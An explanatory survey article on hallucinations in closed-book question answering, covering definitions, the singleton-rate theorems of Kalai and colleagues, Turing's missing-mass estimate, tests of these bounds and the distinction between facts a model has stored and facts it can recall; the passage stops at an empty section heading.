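# False answers from closed-book question-answering models and the spread of misinformation

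## What closed-book question answering is and what counts as a hallucination

Closed-book question answering is the task of answering factual questions with a language model, a program that generates text, without documents or a search engine. The model can use only what it learned in training, and when that is not enough, it often gives a false answer in the same confident prose as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which it presented as one of the most common meanings. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the letters, and said it was listed on the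 New York Stock Exchange. All three answers are false. None of the chatbots abstained, meaning that none declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, the function returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

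p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that come next. Formally, they minimise the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x. A model that has to predict the word after "the capital of France is" in thousands of documents ends up with parameters that favour "Paris". Facts that a model can reproduce for this reason are its parametric knowledge. The model does not contain a list of these facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text is fluent language with no labels for true and false.

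A model answers a question the same way it generates other text, by continuing the input one token at a time. According to *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, the program lists likely next tokens and picks one of the leading candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The same question can therefore get different answers. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, they got three different dates, all wrong.

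Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations and instructions, and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's parameters based on people's judgments of its answers. *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (2025) describes this as the standard way to train chatbots. The later training reduces false answers but does not eliminate them.

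### Closed book and open book

The name "closed-book question answering" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, who compared the task to an exam for which a student has to memorise the material beforehand. In open-book question answering, the system can consult retrieved documents or search results. Roberts and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from existing collections, including Natural Questions (queries that people had typed into a search engine) and TriviaQA (questions from quiz-league websites). Both collections come with documents that contain, or may contain, the answers, but the researchers left these out. Bigger models did better. On TriviaQA's test set, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. A model about as large as the biggest one scored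 61.6% after extra pretraining on names and dates, which was competitive with many systems that looked things up. But the paper also reported as a drawback that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

In *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of a family of small models called nanochat, closed-book accuracy rose with model size. Every model improved sharply when the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, but the relative gain was smaller for the larger models, which already had more of the answers in their parameters.

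Most chatbots today can answer either closed-book or after searching the web. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may search on its own, depending on the question, and the user can also request a search. How often models search varies widely. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four companies' models: GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In real conversations they collected from volunteers, only about 6% of ChatGPT's replies involved a search, although the share has been growing. Many of the other replies will not have been answers to factual questions. The visible sign of a search is usually a few links to sources, and a reader who does not look for them can easily mistake a closed-book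 answer for a researched one.

Letting a model search does not guarantee a better answer. In the same experiment, turning search off for the prompts on which GPT-5.3-chat had used it lowered the average factuality rating from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rating rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41.

### What the word "hallucination" covers

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The definition should also require that the model presents the statement as fact, because otherwise it would include the made-up events in a short story.

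Researchers don't all define hallucination the same way. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

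The term "hallucination" is confusing partly because of its history. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) recounts that it first caught on in machine translation, where it meant a fluent translation with no connection to the source sentence. Such a translation is unfaithful to a supplied text, which is different from being factually wrong. Brunello gives the example of a model that receives a passage listing the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 ft) and answers that the tower is 1,083 metres tall. That answer is both unfaithful and false, but a summary that accurately repeats an error in its source is false and still faithful. Closed-book answering supplies no source text, so answers can only be judged against the facts.

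*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves the word "lie" for cases in which a model has the true answer but gives a false one because its instructions or situation reward the falsehood. Nothing suggests that the three chatbots had the right expansion of PGGB and held it back.

Misinformation is false information in circulation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A hallucination in a chat window becomes misinformation only when someone passes it on. According to Scientific American, a lawyer used ChatGPT while writing a legal brief in 2023 and got into trouble over court cases that did not exist. A hallucination can spread this way without anyone intending to mislead, if a reader does not check it.

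### Two rival words

Many people dislike the term "hallucination" because it suggests a mind with faulty perceptions. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, question the metaphor and discuss "confabulation" as an alternative. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that in medicine, confabulations are false memories that fill gaps in a damaged memory, without any intention to deceive. The term suits the PGGB answers rather well because it implies a gap that has been filled.

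"Confabulation" has two nearly opposite technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (G12D). Kim and colleagues use the word for a confident error that persists through every rephrasing and every change of settings. They would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion", because the model gives the right answer on some attempts.

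In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) make the more radical proposal of calling chatbot output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for its truth. They distinguish soft bullshit, which involves no attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's attitude to truth, from hard bullshit, which does. They argue that chatbots produce at least the soft kind, and perhaps the hard kind too if their design justifies attributing intentions to them. Because the word describes the whole activity, it applies to true answers as much as to false ones and is useless for counting errors, whatever its merits as a warning. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) nevertheless studies the idea empirically, with a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios.

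Indifference to truth fits next-token prediction, in which nothing checks a sentence against the world. It fits the search experiment less well. Amani and colleagues found that when models determined for themselves whether to search, the answers they gave without searching scored higher for factuality than the ones for which they searched. Something in the models distinguishes questions they can handle from questions they can't, although sorting by topic might be enough to produce that result. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words because none of these mental metaphors helps people understand the mistakes. They may be right, but "hallucination" is the term the field uses.

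### Where false answers come from

In the simplest case, the model never learned the fact. It may have been absent from the training text, like something in a private company's files, or it may have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. There is a statistical account of why rare facts are so prone to this.

In other cases, the model has stored the fact but fails to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding, which is having a fact stored in the parameters, from recall, which is producing it when asked. A model may answer correctly that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

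A model can also learn a falsehood. If many people write that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts text well will repeat the claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers imitative falsehoods and built a test to provoke them. They wrote questions that some people get wrong, tried them on OpenAI's GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not try out first. The best model answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access. This standard was generous, since "No comment" and "I don't know" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

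Among the models tested in 2021, larger ones generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions to defeat the largest GPT-3, which could by itself have lowered that model's score. But larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax and no misconception behind them, which points to copying falsehoods from the training text as the cause. The 2021 scores are no guide to how current models perform, but this copying can happen whenever a falsehood is common in the training text.

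Some false answers used to be true. Asked who was secretary of state for Northern Ireland, T5 named James Brokenshire, but the answer key had his successor, Karen Bradley. Roberts and colleagues classed the question as unanswerable without a date. A model's parameters don't change after training, so its answers can go out of date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gives an idea of the scale of this problem. On two weeks of questions about US and Canadian news, switching off web search raised chatbots' error rates by 31 to 46 percentage points.

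Finally, the question may contain a false premise, which a correct answer would have to reject. People who know that Noah built the ark will still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard, an old finding about human readers that Kim and colleagues borrow. Models have the same weakness. Asked in TruthfulQA which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

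A single wrong answer is seldom enough to tell which of these causes produced it. Kim and colleagues propose asking the question again in about ten different wordings that add no information. If the model answers any of them correctly, they treat the knowledge as accessible. The test is practical, but a model can pass it by luck. Among the questions that passed, the median share of rewordings answered correctly was only 17% for the Gemma model and 13% for the Llama model, and some of those correct answers could be guesses when a question has few plausible answers.

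### Hard cases

Lucky guesses also complicate the definition. OpenAI notes that a model with no information about someone's birthday that answers "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A correct guess is true and therefore not a hallucination, even though the model produced it the same way it would have produced a false answer. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, counts such guesses in full. Without search, the news chatbots got 51 to 61% of questions right on a five-option test where blind guessing would yield 20%, but the score doesn't show how many of those answers were lucky. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues credit a model with knowing a fact only if it can answer four different questions about it. The model gets eight attempts at each question and must be correct in more than half of the attempts that can be graded.

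An answer can be partly true because it is imprecise or because it mixes true and false claims. If the reference answer is "1 October 1998", then "1998" is true but imprecise, and hardly a hallucination. Calderon and colleagues label such answers separately and leave them out of the score. A paragraph that mixes true and false claims is harder to deal with. Kalai and colleagues count any text with at least one falsehood as an error, which simplifies proofs but treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 separate claims and marked each one true or false. Their method is more informative for long answers, because a reader may pass on only one sentence.

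A wrong answer may also come with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1962." Kim and colleagues don't count this as hallucination, because the hedge warns the reader to check. The definition above also excludes it, because the model has not presented the date as fact. Grading schemes often don't make this distinction. The one in Kalai and colleagues has only correct, incorrect and abstain, and they acknowledge that it has no proper place for "I would guess". A hedge also has to indicate that the answer may be wrong. ChatGPT's reply about PGGB began by saying that the letters can stand for different things depending on context, but it gave no hint that the expansion that followed might be made up. Even a good hedge protects only the people who see it. Someone who copies the date without the "maybe" spreads misinformation, even though the model's answer was an honest guess.

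## Why rare facts produce false answers

A language model can make false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to become assistants. They also tie the rate of false answers to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They call these facts singletons, and one could in principle count them. This section starts with a simpler version that two of them proved earlier.

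### The 2023 argument

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, imagine a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. The web is full of posts like this, and new ones appear all the time, so a model that predicts text well has to give some probability to lunch posts it has never seen. But nothing in its training text shows which of the unseen posts are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. When the model generates a new lunch post, the meal it describes almost certainly never happened.

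To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and Vempala make five assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and everything in them is true.
- Each document contains at most one fact.
- There are many more false statements than true ones.
- The facts are arbitrary. Once training is over, all the statements the model hasn't seen are equally likely to be true. This excludes systematic facts, such as 17 < 252,395, which a model can work out from a rule.
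- The model is calibrated.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to a model that generates text by grouping all the statements that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group have that same probability, on average, in the source of the training text. A perfect copy of the source meets this modest requirement, but so does a useless model that gives every possible statement the same probability.

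Under these assumptions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, where n is the number of training documents:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny when there are many documents and many ways to be wrong. If half of all lunch posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it writes about.

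### Turing's estimate of what is missing

The link between facts seen once and errors about facts never seen comes from a statistical method that *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. They wanted to estimate the "missing mass", the probability that the next item drawn from a source will be one not yet in the sample. Their estimate is the share of items in the sample that occur exactly once. If someone nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, there is a roughly 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught.

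To see why, take any butterfly out of the sample and treat it as the last one caught. Its species would have been new at that point only if the sample held no other specimen of it, making the butterfly a singleton. In algebraic terms, a fact with probability q is absent from all n draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so it adds q(1 − q)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It adds q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected singleton rate. Summed over all facts, the two differ by at most 1/n.

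The errors need not occur on the singletons, since a model could in principle memorise every one of them. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts of the same kind are missing from the training text.

### From generating to classifying

The 2023 theorem has no questions in it, and no way for the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add both by comparing text generation with a simpler task, which they call "Is-It-Valid". Given a piece of text, the task is to decide whether it is valid or an error. A model that generates only valid text must in some sense be able to tell the two apart, so wherever classification is hopeless, generation should go wrong as well. Their first theorem makes this exact. It uses these symbols:

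- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- p is the probability distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution, and err = p̂(E) is the probability that it generates an error.
- err_iiv is the model's misclassification rate on a validity test. Half of the test items come from p, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise.
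- δ measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

For any model whatever, the theorem gives:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the two ways of failing the test separately. In the first, the model rates a false text above the threshold. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Such mistakes therefore count at least twice as much in generation as in the test.

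If the model rates some valid texts below the threshold, and these make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test. About 30% of a calibrated model's output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. Almost all of that 30% must therefore be errors, which is again twice the 15%. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

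A single unknown birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. Of 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. The right date is half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364 on the error rate, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

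### The singleton bound

To get from one birthday to a whole class of facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single right answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training text answers each question with some probability and otherwise abstains. A singleton is now a question that the text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

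err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The key trick in the proof, as Kalai and colleagues call it, is that what a model learns can't depend on answers it never saw. We can therefore treat the right answers to the unseen questions as if they were drawn after training. No classifier can do better than a coin flip on answers drawn after it was built, so the misclassification rate is at least about half the missing mass. Theorem 1 doubles this bound, and Turing's estimate replaces the missing mass with the singleton rate.

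For example, suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. The term for the number of wrong answers, 2/364, subtracts about half a percentage point from that 20%, and the sample-size term subtracts about 1.5 points. A calibrated model must then get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues give 20% for this example, which is the limit as the number of statements becomes very large. With only a million statements, the sample-size term grows to almost 12 points, and the minimum error rate falls below 8%.

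Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure that nearly attains the minimum error rate, so no proof could raise that minimum much further. The procedure memorises every answer it has seen. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million statements, its error rate would be at most 20.1%. The procedure also shows why adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem. If the text gives a date in 70% of its responses about a person's birthday, a calibrated model that has not learned the date will make one up 70% of the time.

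National capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is about zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Base models in fact rarely get capitals wrong.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 800 of 1,000 birthday statements are about 50 celebrities and the other 200 are about people mentioned once, those 200 people are 80% of the people but only 20% of the statements. The predicted error rate likewise applies when questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more false answers, and someone who asks about celebrities should expect fewer.

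### How well the premises hold

Some of the idealisations are harmless. Real training text contains many errors, but these only add to the false answers, as the imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA did. Real users also ask questions unlike anything in the training text, which should increase the number of false answers further.

Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models. If δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down could reduce the prediction error that pretraining minimises, so pretraining should remove most of the gap in any model flexible enough to make that adjustment. GPT-4 provides some evidence for this. OpenAI found that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs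 from the kind in their theorem. More importantly, nearly everyone uses models that have had later training. Their δ may be large, in which case the theorem sets no minimum for their error rate. The theorem explains why pretraining produces false answers, but other explanations are needed for those that remain after later training.

The most doubtful assumption is that facts are arbitrary and independent. It fits birthdays, but many facts can be partly predicted from others, such as someone's native language from their birthplace. Kalai and Vempala concede that if enough people always ate the same lunch, a model could learn the pattern and make fewer errors.

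Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, analyze the case where some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If the plausible unseen statements that a model makes are true with average probability γ, it will produce γ/(1 − γ) true statements for every false one. For birthdays, γ is 1/365, so the model makes 364 errors for each correct guess. If γ is 1/2, it makes one error per correct guess, and a missing mass of 20% leads to an error rate of about 10%. The singleton rate therefore overstates the expected error rate on facts that a model can partly guess.

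The theorem also requires that there be only one way to write each fact, which is easy to arrange for dates by specifying the format. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when a fact can be worded in several ways. But real facts also overlap. For example, the post about the tuna sandwich implies that Wilkins has been to Salumeria. Kalai and Vempala admit that such complications, or having several facts in one document, might reduce the errors below their minimum. The theorem's simplifications could therefore make the estimate too low or too high, so the exact percentage deserves less trust than the general relation between rare facts and errors.

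### Invented references

This theory does not easily explain made-up books and articles, which have been among the most notorious hallucinations. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in May 2025 in which three chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and gave three different titles, all wrong. A paper usually appears in several places on the web, including its author's web page and CV, publication indexes and the reference lists of other papers. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, so the singleton bound gives little reason to expect errors.

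This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model rather than a missing fact, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Their first theorem also covers this case, since a model that can't represent the difference between valid and invalid texts will have a high misclassification rate.

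"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, and more training text would not help.

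Counting letters is the best example for modern models. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its thinking before it answers, correctly answered 1. If the two models learned from similar text, as OpenAI assumes, the difference must come from the models themselves rather than the text.

No such comparison exists for references. The claim that they have a low singleton rate rests on a plausible argument about how academics publicise their work, and neither paper measures the rate. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which could turn some repeated references into singletons. Almost any error that singletons don't explain could be blamed on a "poor model". Supporting that explanation would require showing that a title appears many times in the training text and the model still fails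 to produce it. Researchers have since looked for this failure of recall in other kinds of facts.

### Tests of the singleton relation

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experiments on the relation between singletons and errors. Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on film facts written in a fixed order (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year). They repeated some facts more than others to vary the singleton rate. As this rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated facts that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

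That slope is half as steep as the bound would be for a perfectly calibrated model. The result is still compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality itself. They found that the exact coefficients varied too much between models and datasets to be worth estimating.

The researchers then further trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on synthetic biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models made fewer false statements when there were fewer singletons. To test the role of calibration, the researchers repeated 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training, with a singleton rate of about 28%. This made the smallest T5 model less calibrated and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. They think the model became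 overconfident about the repeated facts and so produced unfamiliar statements less often.

The remedy is less useful for question answering than it sounds. In the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced false statements by 8 to 10%, but late repetition increased them. The 40% figure applies to biographies that the model generated without a question. Miao and Kearns also had the model complete sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is", a task much closer to closed-book question answering. There, repetition brought no lasting gain, while the untreated model slowly continued to improve. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so the paper was not an entirely independent test of their theory.

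Uzunoglu and colleagues ran a looser test on a much larger model, gpt-oss-20b. They trained it to name materials from a description of their properties, and defined singletons as combinations of chemical elements that appeared once in the training set. When they raised the share of singletons, the model proposed more correct and more incorrect formulas that were not in the training set, as expected for facts that a model can partly guess.

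The researchers built the training sets for all of these experiments themselves. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that the training data of commercial models is rarely available, so outsiders can't count the singletons behind a chatbot's answers. There is good evidence that errors rise with the share of singletons in small models, but nobody has shown that 20% singletons means 20% errors in a large one.

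### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some researchers make a much stronger claim, that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises several such arguments. Xu and colleagues, for instance, show that no language model can learn every computable function, so each must be wrong on some inputs. This result doesn't establish how often models hallucinate, and Suzuki and colleagues show that hallucinations can become statistically negligible with enough good training data.

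Karpowicz's theorem is about how a model combines what its parts have stored. He pictures the parts as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer, and lists four requirements for that answer. The answer should report the stored knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the parts supplied, draw on every relevant part, and be the best the knowledge allows. He proves that no method of combination can meet all four requirements when the parts compete over a fact they share.

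The title overstates the result, which is conditional because the conflict disappears when the parts do not compete. Karpowicz also proves only that there is excess confidence, measured by an accounting rule he has to choose, and he says himself that an overconfident answer may be correct. In one of his examples, a model is asked about the outcome of trade talks. It could reply that the two countries were negotiating but that it doesn't know the result. Karpowicz counts this as a compromise because the user may find it unsatisfying, but it is a good answer for someone worried about misinformation.

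Kalai and Vempala say that their theorem, published in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI gives the counterexample of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with the calculator or database. As long as the database is correct, the program never hallucinates.

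In the birthday example, a model that answers correctly whenever it has seen the birthday and otherwise abstains can avoid errors despite the bound because it is miscalibrated. If the missing mass is 20%, then in 20% of cases it outputs "I don't know" where the training text would have given a date, so its miscalibration, δ, is 20%. Subtracting δ from a singleton rate of about 20% leaves a minimum error rate of about zero.

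"Miscalibrated" here means only that the model abstains more often than abstentions appear in the text it learned from. The same model could still be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, where its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It would give the birthdays it has learned with 100% confidence and be correct about all of them.

Giving up calibration, however, is not enough to prevent false answers. A model that answers "15 June" for everyone whose birthday it hasn't seen is badly miscalibrated and almost always wrong. Das and Srivastava prove, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will almost certainly hallucinate. If the model spreads that probability widely, most of it goes to false statements, because true ones are so rare. It could instead concentrate the probability on a few statements,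 but it has no way to pick the true ones. A model can avoid hallucination completely only by never saying anything that was not in its training text. The proof assumes that unseen facts are arbitrary, and Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's answers could let it say new things with fewer errors.

The abstaining program therefore refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but not the theorem, which is about models that imitate the distribution of their training text. A closed-book model that has never seen someone's birthday can still only abstain or guess, and a guess at a birthday is almost always wrong. The program can also look up whether its database has an entry for a question, whereas a neural network has no list of the facts it has learned and must estimate whether it knows the answer.

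## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

The singleton bound concerns facts that a model had no chance to learn. A model can also answer incorrectly about a fact stored in its parameters, and the two errors look the same to the person asking.

Earlier researchers mostly attributed false answers to missing knowledge. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the same people, places and things as a quiz question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the documents caused the improvement. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. Mallen and colleagues reached a similar view in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), which Li (2026) cites in *Incompressible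 Knowledge Probes* for the finding that knowledge stored in a model's parameters fails on less popular facts where looking things up succeeds.

Calderon and colleagues question this explanation. In their title, "empty shelves" are facts a model never stored, and "lost keys" are facts it stored but can't recall. They argue that lost keys are now the main problem for the strongest models.

### Separating encoding from recall

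Outsiders can't inspect the parameters of most commercial models, and it is unclear how reliably anyone could read facts from those parameters. Calderon and colleagues therefore use a model's behaviour to judge whether it has encoded a fact. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text in which it probably first encountered that fact.

Suppose the fact is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and that the Wikipedia article names the band before the club. The test has three parts:

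- To test encoding, the researchers give the model the article's text up to the word "Boardwalk" and have it continue. In a second task, the same text ends with a question about where the band first played. Thinking, the text that a model generates for itself before answering, is off, so that the model can't easily work out the answer from other facts.
- To test knowledge, they ask four questions without the article. Two ask where Oasis played their first gig, one in Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language. The other two ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model answers them once with thinking and once without.
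- To test recognition, they turn the same four questions into multiple-choice questions with four options.

A model passes a question or task if it gets more than half of its eight attempts right, leaving out any that can't be graded. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Combining the encoding and knowledge results gives five "knowledge profiles". The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in four of the models.

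| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
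| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The facts come from WikiProfile, a benchmark the researchers built with Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, picked out facts that a reader could not easily guess, wrote the questions and used Google Search to find ambiguous ones. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained. The researchers then collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models.

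GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 98%. Without thinking, however, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. In models trained to think, thinking enabled recall of 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. GPT-5 had encoded about three quarters of the facts it still could not recall after thinking.

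In Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma3 family, larger models stored more facts and also recalled a larger share of the facts they had stored. The 1-billion-parameter model recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4-billion one 24%, the 12-billion one 37% and the 27-billion one 47%. These shares come from dividing direct recall by encoding in the paper's results. Calderon and colleagues themselves conclude that making a model larger helps it store facts but does not necessarily help it recall them. Encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, but the larger models had far more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

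### Is the encoding test too generous?

A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact, but all four questions to know it. This difference alone would produce a gap between the two rates. If results on each question were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the Wikipedia text, would "encode" 99% of facts and "know" only 66%. Those figures are close to the real ones, but results on questions about the same fact are surely not independent, which makes the effect smaller.

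A fairer comparison leaves out the reverse questions, since the encoding tasks use only the direct order. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and failed at least one for the other 17% or so. A smaller gap therefore remains.

The Wikipedia text might also let a model guess the answer. Its median length is 100 words, and a model that knows a lot about British music could perhaps guess a Manchester club from a paragraph about a Manchester band. The researchers tried to exclude facts that the text made easy to guess, and the smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of facts, so fluency alone is not enough to pass. But a larger model is better at guessing. Running the encoding test on facts from after a model's training, which it can't have stored, would show how often it passes by guessing.

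Some evidence suggests that the encoding test measures more than good guessing. Thinking helped models answer correctly on 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but on less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect this if thinking helps a model find facts it has stored, but also if the facts that pass the test are simply easier, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

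Even a perfect encoding test would count facts that most users can't get a model to recall. Someone who asks which band first played at the Boardwalk doesn't supply the opening of the Oasis article as a hint. The distinction between facts a model hasn't stored and facts it can't recall matters more to developers, because more training text or a larger model could add missing facts, while improving recall may require better training after pretraining.

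### Little-known facts

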